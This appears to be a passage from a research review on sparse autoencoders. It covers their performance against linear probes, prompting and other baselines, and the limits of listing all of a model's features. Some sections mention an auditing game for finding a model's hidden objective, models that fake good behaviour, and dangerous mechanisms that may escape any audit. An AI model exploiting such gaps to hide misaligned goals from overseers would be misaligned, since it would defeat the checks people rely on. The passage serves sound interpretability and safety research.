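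Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared linear probes on the activations with classifiers on TopK SAE codes across their eight text-classification tasks, without limiting the number of latents. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAE classifiers averaged 94.6% accuracy and the linear probes 95.6%. The probes were ahead on seven tasks and virtually tied on the eighth. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, both methods averaged 92.2%. So without a limit on latents, using an SAE loses little accuracy on ordinary tasks but does not add any.

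### What the results imply about the dictionary

Sam Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, disputed in an exchange with the DeepMind team that SAE probes losing to linear probes shows that the dictionaries are incomplete or that their latents don't match the model's features. He expects that even if an SAE broke activations down into understandable latents with nothing missing, sparse probes on those latents might not transfer much better than dense ones. He thinks the experiments instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. He considers the results valuable, but thinks they count against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs.

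A commenter on the same post made a related objection. The experiments look for a human concept in the model. If the model's own concept differs slightly from the one in the labels, a faithful dictionary will contain the model's version, and a probe that uses it will make mistakes by the standard of the labels. A supervised linear probe can adjust to the human version because it trains on the labels. The commenter also argued that an SAE probe can learn only a subset of what a linear probe can. This is nearly right, but latents have thresholds, so an SAE probe can express some things a linear probe cannot. For example, if two latents point in opposite directions, one for very positive reviews and one for very negative ones, their sum detects strong opinions of either kind, which no single direction in the activation can do.

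Smith and colleagues partly agree with the objection. In hindsight, they are less sure that even an ideal SAE should win on OOD data, and they list four possible reasons for the result:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not give a good sparse probe.
- It may be such a combination, but the SAE's latents capture the concepts only in a distorted form.
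- The dictionary may lack some of the directions that carry the signal.
- The dictionary may represent spurious cues just as well as the true signal, so the probe has no reason to prefer the signal.

They suspect a mixture of these reasons. The second and third are defects of the SAE, while the fourth could hold even for a good SAE. They think the first may be a sign of a fundamental problem, because people want to find concepts like harmful intent, and a method that does not isolate such concepts is of limited use even if it describes the model correctly.

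In the exchange with Marks, a member of the team defended the negative conclusion by pointing to the size of the gap. The team member said that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the SAE did not find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept for the model or because the SAE is poor. The team member added that the probing result was only one of several reasons for the change of view, and that the team disagreed about how much weight it deserved.

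The strength of this reply depends on how many latents are used. The gap was large with a single latent, but the team reports that most of it disappeared with five or more, leaving mainly poorer transfer. Nobody knows how many latents it should take to represent harmful intent, so the failure of single latents is weak evidence against the dictionary. The results for several latents are closer to the "close but worse" outcome that the team said it could accept.

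The probe on the reconstruction is better evidence about completeness. Marks's objection does not apply to it because it was a dense probe, so the result doesn't depend on whether classifiers that use few concepts generalise better. If the dictionary had missed nothing, the reconstruction would have equalled the activation and the probe would have lost no performance. The loss was 0.039 to 0.048 on the OOD prompts, so the SAE changed something that mattered for detecting harmful intent. Bricken and colleagues found something similar in their classifier study. Where latents did worse than raw activations, adding the SAE's error to the inputs closed the gap. A classifier on the error alone did about as well as one on the latents or the activations. They suggest that shrinkage leaves a faint copy of every latent in the error, which would explain this without any missing features, but they did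 not test it.

Tests on artificial data also offer a partial answer to Marks, because the right dictionary is available there. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested classifiers on new combinations of features, where a linear probe could go wrong by relying on a feature that had only accompanied the right one in training. With up to 500 features, classifiers on the codes from traditional dictionary learning were right 92% of the time, against 83% for the linear probe. So a good enough dictionary can beat a linear probe on OOD data, at least when the concept is a single feature and the activations really are sparse sums. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that SAEs lose to linear probes because their dictionaries are bad, not because the idea of sparse features is flawed. Harmful intent may correspond much less neatly to a single feature, so their result doesn't show how a perfect SAE would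 do in DeepMind's experiment.

Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for example by removing those that look irrelevant to the task. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small version of this. For three tasks on which an SAE probe had transferred badly, they had a language model describe the probe's eight latents and a second model rank them by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the OOD score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, and did not help on the third. These gains were much smaller than the drop in the probes' scores on the new kind of text. In the "living room" task, the latent ranked least relevant, described as being about laboratory equipment, had the highest OOD score of the eight, although all eight scored poorly.

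All of these comparisons use labelled examples, so they do not measure how well an SAE finds concepts that nobody has labelled. Someone who searches a dictionary without labels has to rely on the descriptions of the latents, and these can be wrong even when the latent detects a concept well. In one of the 113 tasks, the best latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a person searching the descriptions for Italy would not have found it.

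## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods at other practical tasks?

Besides probing a model's activations, researchers have used SAEs to change what a model writes, remove knowledge from it, correct a biased classifier, and look for problems that nobody had specified in advance. Simpler methods exist for most of these tasks, and they have usually done at least as well as SAEs when the researcher already knew which concept mattered.

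### Steering on AxBench

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes so that the text moves towards a chosen concept. A common way to steer with an SAE is to add a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activation at every token. In 2024, Anthropic strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge latent and produced a chatbot that kept mentioning the bridge in its answers. This doesn't show whether asking the model to mention the bridge would have worked as well.

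*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for that comparison. It uses the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. The 500 concepts for each layer come from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept has a latent that supposedly matches it. Methods that need labels got 72 examples with each concept and 72 without it.

Each method then had to make the model include the concept while answering ordinary instructions. A language model judged every answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

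$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score 0, so an answer that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction gets 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths per concept, chose the best one on five instructions and scored it on five others.

The SAE's competitors included:

- prompting, in which a language model writes an instruction telling the model to include the concept
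- finetuning, including LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights
- difference of means, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it
- ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues, which learns one direction for both detecting and producing a concept

Averaged over the four layers, prompting scored 0.894, LoRA 0.615, ReFT-r1 0.543, difference of means 0.239 and the SAE 0.165. Compared concept by concept, prompting beat the SAE 94.5% of the time and difference of means beat it 58.7% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Steering along the direction of a supervised linear probe did worse than the SAE, scoring 0.098, although the probe was among the best methods at detecting the concepts.

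Wu and colleagues say the SAE did poorly at least partly because Neuronpedia's descriptions often concern single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. When they used labelled examples instead of descriptions to choose the latent, its average AUROC for detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about level with a classifier that only counts words (0.914). The steering score did not improve (0.157), so a latent that detects a concept well is evidently not always good for steering.

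### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, think the usual way of choosing latents is to blame. Researchers look at the texts that activate a latent, but a latent can respond to a word without making the model write about it. Arad and colleagues therefore measure a latent's effect on the output:

1. Convert the latent's decoder direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does with its final activation, and list the 20 highest-scoring tokens.
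2. Run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," with the latent turned up strongly.
3. Among the 20 tokens, find the one that the model now ranks highest as the next token, and record its rank r and its probability p.

With |V| for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is the difference between P with the latent turned up and P without. When the token ranks near the top, P is almost equal to p. The test requires one run of the model per latent and no labelled data.

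One latent at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" and has an output score close to zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for "hair" at layer 22 has an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. High output scores were common only in the last third of the network.

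Arad and colleagues reran the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B and averaged only over latents with an output score of at least 0.1. In this table, the first five rows and the SAE's original result are from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (a finetuning method) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
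| SAE, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of the gain did not come from selecting latents. Their rerun without any selection scored well above the original result, a gap they attribute to different instructions or an unstable judge. At layer 31, that gap accounts for about three quarters of the total gain. Compared with the rerun, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

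The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. LoRA's score covers all 500 concepts, while the selected SAE score covers only those whose latents passed the test, and those may be easier for every method. The test seems to predict which latents will steer well, and it takes little compute, but it doesn't help someone whose concept has a latent that fails it.

Other ways of selecting latents have had mixed success. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), choosing latents by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token improved steering on all three models tested, most of all on the smallest. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes each latent by both the text that activates it and its effect on the output. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, selecting latents by these descriptions beat no selection by 23.2% and Arad and colleagues' output score by 30.5%. If both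 percentages use the same measure, the output score did slightly worse than no selection there. The steering score without selection was 0.140, so selecting by descriptions raised it to only about 0.17, compared with AxBench's figure of 0.731 for prompting at that layer.

Steering with several latents at once doesn't reliably help either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several ways of ranking latents and found that none made steering improve steadily as more top-ranked latents were added. Beyond some number, latents with little effect or the opposite effect outweighed the useful ones.

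Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report the most favourable result for SAEs in *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced the automatic descriptions with human labels, taken from the tags users gave their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and physics. They labelled a latent "baseball" if it fired on a large share of the tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely elsewhere. After removing rare tags and latents with a very low output score, they kept the 50 best matches per forum.

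On Gemma-2-9B, the latents for several forums steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though still worse than prompting. The output-score filter helped only modestly, so most of the gain came from better matches between latents and labels. The SAEs were very sparse, with an L0 of about 10, but less sparse ones did about as well.

Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on their own concepts, which weakens the comparison. Prompting scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand than an automatic description, and LoRA might well have improved too. Their best evidence is the score for including the concept, where the gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed. Their method needs a large labelled dataset, though, and not needing labels was supposed to be the advantage of SAEs. They think prompting is hard to match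 because developers train models to follow instructions. They call steering with latents "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for checking what a latent means than for a product.

### Removing knowledge

Unlearning aims to remove a body of knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities alone. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried this in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), using two small Gemma models and questions about biology that could help someone make weapons. Pushing the value of a single biology latent below zero made the model fail some of the questions, with few side effects. Setting latents to zero did not work, possibly because this removes only what the SAE captured and leaves the rest of the information in the reconstruction error.

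Farrell and colleagues had to change several latents at once to remove several topics, and the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing method based on finetuning. They conclude that SAEs, or the ways of intervening on them, would have to improve before this approach could compete.

### Removing a misleading cue from a classifier

SAEBench's test for removing a spurious correlation is based on an experiment by Marks and colleagues on short professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Because gender matched profession in every training example, the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

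Their method, SHIFT, relies on a person's judgement. They first found 67 latents that contributed to the classifier's answers. They then read examples of text that activated each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to a person's profession, such as latents that promote feminine words in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still set to zero.

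The table gives accuracy in percent on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Ideally, the classifier would predict profession perfectly and gender no better than chance (50%). "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy for profession among the four groups.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
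| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Removing 55 neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with retraining did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data from the start. Marks and colleagues could not interpret neurons well enough to judge them, so they used the balanced labels to choose which 55 to remove. Removing these neurons still worked much worse than removing latents. Concept bottleneck probing, the only competing method in the table that doesn't use balanced labels, gives the classifier only the activation's similarity to a list of concept vectors.

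A much simpler method works about as well on this task. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, removed gendered words from the biased biographies and trained a probe on the averaged token embeddings. The probe was 92.7% accurate on unbiased data, compared with 89% for a probe trained on unbiased data. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the post used a different model's embeddings (Pythia's worked less well) and the 92.7% comes from a single random seed. But they suggest the task mostly required spotting words like "she".

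Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and is now less confident that SHIFT would work on a more complicated cue. He still thinks the underlying idea is sound because it lets a person remove a known cue without any labelled data that isolate it, which he says very few other methods can do. He gives the harder example of distinguishing a model that reports what it believes is correct from one that reports what it thinks a person believes is correct. Deleting a list of words would not help there, and the two models may give the same answers on all the available data. Another participant doubted that this problem would arise in practice if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

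No test on such a harder case has settled the question. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model and found that a single SAE was enough to improve a biased classifier on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs reached about 85% of their final score after the first 10% of training. Chanin's later audit of SAEBench found that automated scores of this kind can fall as training continues, so they are weak evidence about an SAE's quality. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested a new way of finding relevant latents on the biographies. Its baselines include SHIFT and a linear probe on latents, but not word deletion.

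### The auditing game

Finding a hidden problem is different because the person doesn't know which concept to look for. In 2025, Marks and others ran an auditing game in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. Marks counts this game among the tasks where SAE-based methods at first seemed to be the best available. Semantic search, which finds texts by meaning instead of exact words, then proved to be a good baseline when applied to the training data.

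Marks thinks a strong baseline can show that a task was easier than it looked, which makes success at it weaker evidence for SAEs, or that interpretability in general is less necessary than people thought. He thinks the auditing game mostly shows that interpretability is less necessary, since people turned out to be able to understand training data quite well without looking inside the model. When Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes could also reveal faults in datasets, he leaned more towards the conclusion that the task was easier than it looked, because inspecting a probe is arguably an interpretability method too.

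To use semantic search, an auditor needs access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have, and some idea of what to search for. An SAE instead requires access to the model's activations, and someone has to pay to train it. The better method for an audit may therefore depend on what the developer is willing to share.

### Known and unknown concepts

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a position paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), argues that SAEs do badly at tasks that start with a known concept and well at tasks that look for an unknown one. (Three of the five authors also developed the theory of atomic features.) In probing, steering and unlearning, the researcher starts with a concept, such as sycophancy, and acts on it. The paper attributes the poor results there to two facts: a reconstruction contains less information than the activation, and developers have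 already trained models to follow prompts. In other tasks, the researcher is trying to find the concept, for example by asking which properties of a headline attract readers. The paper calls such a concept unknown even if it is a familiar one, like surprise, as long as the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand.

Their main example is a 2025 method, led by Movva, for generating hypotheses from text. It starts from texts with a number attached, such as headlines and how many readers they attracted, and has three steps:

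1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the texts.
2. Select the latents that best predict the number.
3. Have a language model describe those latents. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests attract more readers.

According to the position paper, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The alternatives included asking a language model for hypotheses, topic models, counts of short phrases, and the same method without the SAE.

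Other groups have used SAEs in a similar way to compare models and check data. One group found that the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, is better than the 7-billion version at using archaic spellings such as "wood" for "would". Movva and others looked for properties of responses that predict people's preferences in the data developers use to train chatbots. People often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. Someone training a model on those preferences would want to know this, and might not have thought to check.

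The position paper also counts tracing a model's computation as discovery. In one example, a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "it". Before the model began the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, and the line ended in "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. In another example, a model adding 36 and 59 combined a latent for a final digit of 5 with one for adding numbers near 40 and 50. Researchers would probably not have thought to train probes for these steps. However, such explanations also contain error nodes that nobody can interpret.

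The paper's strongest point is that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests do well, the researcher can label the headlines directly and test the claim without the SAE. A latent that fires on only some protest headlines can still lead to the right hypothesis, even though it would be a poor detector. But these tests catch only wrong hypotheses. If the dictionary has no latent for a concept, or other latents have absorbed most of its cases, the concept may never come up, and the tests wouldn't reveal the omission. Such omissions are a serious problem for someone searching a model for dangers, but they matter little to a social scientist who wants a few good ideas.

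### Whether the division fits the evidence

Steering and unlearning fit well with the division between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. The better steering results bring SAEs closer to finetuning and prompting, but prompting still works better, and the most favourable result depends on human labels. Peng, Movva and colleagues don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they cite Arad and colleagues' work as a sign of progress.

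SHIFT doesn't fit neatly on either side. Gender is a known concept by the time someone removes its latents, but no labels isolate it, so the standard supervised methods don't apply. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this, and perhaps 35% comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. A member of the DeepMind team thinks nearly the opposite, that most of the impressive uses of SAEs come from hypothesis generation and discovery. The evidence so far gives Marks's position little support, because the one prominent example turned out to have a simple solution.

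SAEs have a better record at discovery, but they have faced fewer tests against strong competitors there. The best evidence for them is the hypothesis-generation study, which compared SAEs with several reasonable alternatives. However, it shares authors with the position paper, and language models have improved a lot since 2025, so asking one for hypotheses might now do better. The position paper mentions no comparison with another method for the archaic spellings or the preference data. Researchers did look for simple alternatives in the auditing game and in debugging datasets, and both times they found one that worked. Another participant in the exchange with Marks thought it still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to the model's internals.

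Success at discovery would also be weak evidence that latents match a model's features. Movva's method trains its SAE on embeddings to learn about headlines, so a latent only has to pick out headlines with something in common. SAEs trained on random networks also had latents that were easy to describe, mostly for single words. The alternatives the position paper lists do not include an SAE trained on a random network, so it is unknown how much the method gains from learned structure in the embeddings.

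## Can the features of a model be listed in full?

An incomplete dictionary can still give a social scientist good ideas about headlines. Enumerative safety, the plan to certify a model as safe from a full list of its features, needs a much more complete one because its conclusion covers everything the model might do. If a model has 10 million features and a dictionary has correct latents for 99% of them, 100,000 features are still missing, and nobody knows whether any of those are dangerous.

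### What the safety argument needs

The argument has five requirements, each with its own assumption.

1. There must be a fact of the matter about which features exist. This assumes that the model's computation divides into definite units, whatever method a researcher uses to look for them. The latents that change with a dictionary's size count against this, and the evidence of Peng and colleagues that many latents persist in larger dictionaries counts for it.
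2. Some method must find those features. For an SAE, this assumes that the dictionary with the lowest training loss is the correct one, which was often false on artificial data with known features.
3. The method must find nearly all of them, including rare ones. This assumes that the training text contains every feature often enough, and the tests on Claude 3 Sonnet described below bear on it most directly.
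4. The description of each feature must hold in every case. This assumes that a latent fires wherever its concept is present, but absorption leaves the "starts with S" latent silent on "short".
5. There must be a way to check that the list is finished. This assumes that someone can tell whether the part of the activation outside the dictionary contains any features. So far, nobody can interpret most of that part, although it affects the model's predictions.

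Success on one requirement is weak evidence of success on the others. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) separate four outcomes: recovering the right structure, describing latents accurately, identifying the computations that the model uses, and doing well at a practical task. They note that a latent can be useful for controlling a model even when the explanation of how it works is wrong.

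Their example comes from earlier research by Makelov and others, and a small case shows how it works. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 on texts about Paris and 0 on texts about Tokyo, but no later layer uses it. The second strongly affects the answer, but it is 0 on both kinds of text. A researcher who suspects that the direction (0.71, 0.71) represents the city edits the Tokyo activation, (0, 0), to have the same component along that direction as the Paris activation, (1, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5). The answer changes, which seems to confirm that the model uses this direction to represent the city. But the answer changed only because the edit made the second number nonzero, which never happens when the model processes either kind of text normally. An auditor therefore can't confirm an entry on the list just by showing that editing it has the expected effect.

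### Coverage and the frequency of concepts

Templeton and colleagues tested how many concepts their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet covered. They gave the model a short prompt that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A description of mid-20th-century physicists that gave Feynman as an example would not count, but one that said "especially Richard Feynman" would just barely count.

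Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the test could miss a latent that was not among the five most active or that had a poor description. Larger dictionaries covered more. For example, the two larger ones had a group of latents about earthquakes, but the researchers found nothing similar in the corresponding part of the smallest.

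To see what determines whether a concept gets a latent, Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods. They estimated how often each concept occurs by searching for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data. This estimate is rough because a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb. Common elements almost always had a latent and rare ones usually did not, and latents began to appear at a similar concept frequency in all four categories.

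A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by each dictionary's number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

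Zipf's law may explain this, as Templeton and colleagues speculate. Under this law, the n-th most common item in a collection has a frequency of roughly

$$f_n = \frac{c}{n}$$

where c is a constant. If a dictionary with N live latents covers the N most common features, the rarest one it covers has a frequency of c/N. With c a little below 1, this matches the result.

By this rule, finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If an SAE also needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the amount of training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training computation is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data, so it grows with the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million live latents to 1 billion is an 83-fold increase and would take about 7,000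 times as much computation, unless someone finds a more efficient method.

The relation has two possible causes, because the SAE's training data closely resembled Claude's own. The SAE may have seen too few examples of a rare concept, or Claude may never have developed a feature for it, in which case the dictionary isn't missing anything. Claude knows all of the London boroughs, including those with no feature in the dictionary, which suggests that the first cause is at least part of the explanation.

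A model may not need a dedicated feature for everything it knows. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together be enough to identify New York City. The reconstruction could then contain the information without a latent for the city, so gaps in the dictionary are weaker evidence of lost information. This doesn't help an auditor much, because a dangerous concept that the model represents by combining harmless ones would not appear on the list by name.

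### Olah's "dark matter"

In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah estimates how many features the largest dictionary might lack. He puts the number it found at 13 million. These include latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and where its streets cross. Olah assumes that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If each has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found, or more than a billion, and each is correspondingly rarer.

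He gives two other reasons to expect very rare features. Claude knows who Chris Olah is, but the dictionaries are a long way from containing a latent for him. Models may also have features for particular passages they have memorised, and there could be a huge number of these. Rare features might therefore be the vast majority, although each matters less because it is seldom present. Olah compares them to dark matter, which astronomers cannot observe directly. He thinks it may be effectively impossible to find features below some frequency unless someone discovers a much more efficient form of dictionary learning, and he leaves open whether that will happen. (Engels and colleagues used the same term for an SAE's reconstruction error, which may have other causes besides missing features.)

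The weakest step in the estimate is the assumption that each fact has its own feature. Claude could represent a coffee shop through features for its street, neighbourhood and type of business, with no feature for the shop itself. If it represents most facts this way, the true number of features could be far below a billion. The note is also informal, so the hundredfold figure is best read as an illustration of how large the gap could be.

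### A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens

The difficulty is easy to see with 500 million training tokens, the amount that Korznikov and colleagues used for their SAEs. A feature that occurs once per billion tokens is expected to occur

$$500{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.5$$

times in that data. If the occurrences are independent, the chance that the feature never appears is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. There is a 30% chance that it appears once and a 9% chance that it appears more than once. An SAE can't learn a direction for a feature it has never seen, and one example among 500 million would have almost no effect on the training loss. If it took 1,000 examples to learn the feature, the SAE would need a trillion tokens, 2,000 times as many.

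A feature this rare could still matter. If a chatbot processes 100 billion tokens a day, and the feature is as common in its conversations as in the training text, the feature will appear about 100 times a day. If it responds to a particular method of attack, an auditor would need it most at those times.

Even a perfect latent for such a feature would probably be classed as dead, because it would have about a 99% chance of never activating on the 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues used to identify dead latents. Some of the latents they counted as dead may therefore have worked but rarely activated, although most were probably training defects.

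It's also hard to test whether the description of a rare latent holds in every case. In the 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic describes a way to measure how often a latent fires when its concept is present. Claude rates how relevant the concept is to each passage in a large sample of ordinary text, and the researchers check whether the latent fired on the relevant ones. They tested four well-known latents from Claude 3 Sonnet this way on 160,000 passages, about 20 million tokens. They couldn't get a result for the Golden Gate Bridge because too few passages mentioned it. Other latents didn't fire on some relevant passages, and there was some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic. Claude would have to read about 100 billion tokens to collect even 100 relevant passages for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

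Researchers can make rare concepts more common in the training data, and Lamsiyah and colleagues list such specialised sampling among the methods that improve coverage of these concepts. For example, a researcher worried about biological weapons can add biology papers. But the researcher must then decide in advance what to look for, which a complete list was supposed to make unnecessary.

No available check can establish that a list of features is complete. Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs and found that each had latents the others lacked, which shows that the list from any one of them was incomplete. Even if new training runs stopped finding new latents, the list could be incomplete, because all the runs would use similar text and miss the same rare features.

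### Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They distinguish finding the true set of concepts inside a model from building imperfect tools that are good enough for particular jobs, such as working out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. They consider it clear that current SAEs are far from finding the true set. They are also unsure whether such a set exists, and they doubt that all of SAEs' known flaws can be fixed.

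They chose to test the second aim. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually be useful for ambitious work, they should already make something new possible. Their experiment on harmful intent and other groups' negative results contributed to the decision. Researchers also kept finding new faults in SAEs, including absorption, missing features and latents that often fail to fire. The few cases where SAEs beat good baselines mostly involved narrow or artificial tasks, such as detecting whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern for searching text). In the exchange with Marks, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argued that if SAEs were a big advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find good uses for them.

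Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs and related methods, including transcoders, were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so. They thought the field had probably invested too much in these methods, but they expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. They wanted future research to focus on understanding specific faults instead of making small gains in reconstruction. The team moved to other topics, including how a model changes during further training, and models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive.

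The decision makes sense for a team choosing where to spend its time, but it is weaker evidence about enumerative safety. Most of the value of a feature list comes once it is complete. A dictionary with 60% or even 90% of a model's features supports no guarantee, so progress toward a full list wouldn't necessarily bring steady practical gains. The evidence on rare features and on wrong dictionaries that still reach low loss is more relevant to whether the list can be completed.

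### Whether better training could find a canonical list

Even on artificial data with a definite list of features, SAEs recovered only some of them, so their failures on language models are weak evidence that the models have no definite features. Smith and colleagues admit that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. They saw Matryoshka SAEs as a recent reason for optimism because a fairly small change to the loss reduced absorption a lot.

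Changing the training objective can greatly affect how many features are recovered. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe Group Bias Adaptation, a training method that assigns groups of latents to different target frequencies. On artificial data with 128 features, the method recovered all of them when its targets covered the true frequencies, but 3.9% when the targets were wrong. A good objective can therefore find the correct list, at least in a small artificial case, but this one depends on knowing roughly how common the features are, and nobody knows that for a language model.

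The list might also need entries that are not single directions. In another note from 2024, Olah separates two ideas that earlier papers had combined under the name "linear representation". The first is that each feature is a single direction, and the second is that features add together and that strengthening a feature just scales its vector. He thinks the second idea matters much more, and a curved feature, such as the days of the week, can satisfy it. Each point on the curve then has its own direction, so a list of directions would be infinitely long, and no choice of a few of them is special. A list with one entry for the whole week could still be finite. Olah thinks most interpretability research could adapt to this, but he is not confident that any of his definitions will last.

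This is probably the best reply to the evidence that dictionaries of different sizes contain different features, because many of the differences could come from dividing the same curves and families in different ways. It doesn't reduce the amount of data needed to find rare features.

### SAEs as a form of clustering

In the discussion after Google DeepMind's announcement, a member of the team described SAEs as an unsupervised technique that makes partial sense of activations, closer to a clustering algorithm than to a method for discovering the model's true directions. Clustering algorithms group similar items. If such an algorithm sorts a library's books into 10 groups and then into 100, both results may be useful, and there is little point in asking which is the true one.

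On this view, most of the stability results are unsurprising, because clusters usually depend on how many the researcher asks for, on the starting values and on the data. The same team member approved of Anthropic's work on cross-layer transcoders partly because its researchers accept that they may have to adjust the latents by hand, which one would not do to a true list of features.

Marks agreed with most of this, but he thinks SAEs do slightly more than cluster, because they also loosely connect the clusters to mechanisms inside the model. The successful interventions on latents support his view. So does the large share of latents in small dictionaries that persisted in larger ones, which is higher than one would expect if the divisions were arbitrary. But clusters can also persist if the data contain some well-separated groups, so the clustering view can be right about most of a dictionary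 even if a core of common features is real.

### Whether approximate understanding is enough

Marks draws a different conclusion from the same evidence. He says he hadn't fully realised that many people valued SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety, and he accepts that those people should now be much less optimistic. But he never thought it clear that an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model would be worth much more than a vague one. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a rough version should already be useful.

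Smith and colleagues make a similar point about specific tasks. A decent approximation of what the model computes may be enough to debug a strange failure, learn what deception looks like inside a model, or detect a model that fakes its good behaviour. An investigator who already has a suspicious transcript needs to find the latents that matter in that transcript, and can test the explanation with experiments. The investigation may fail if a latent is missing, but the investigator will often notice the gap in the explanation.

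The disagreement depends on what the safety case has to establish. Approximate tools can provide evidence that a model is doing something wrong, and several imperfect tools together may catch most problems. But they cannot establish that a model has no dangerous mechanism, because one could exist in the part nobody searched. Accepting Marks's position therefore means giving up the guarantee that Elhage and colleagues hoped for. Anyone who thinks a very capable model might hide its behaviour will consider that a serious loss.

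### Decomposing the parameters

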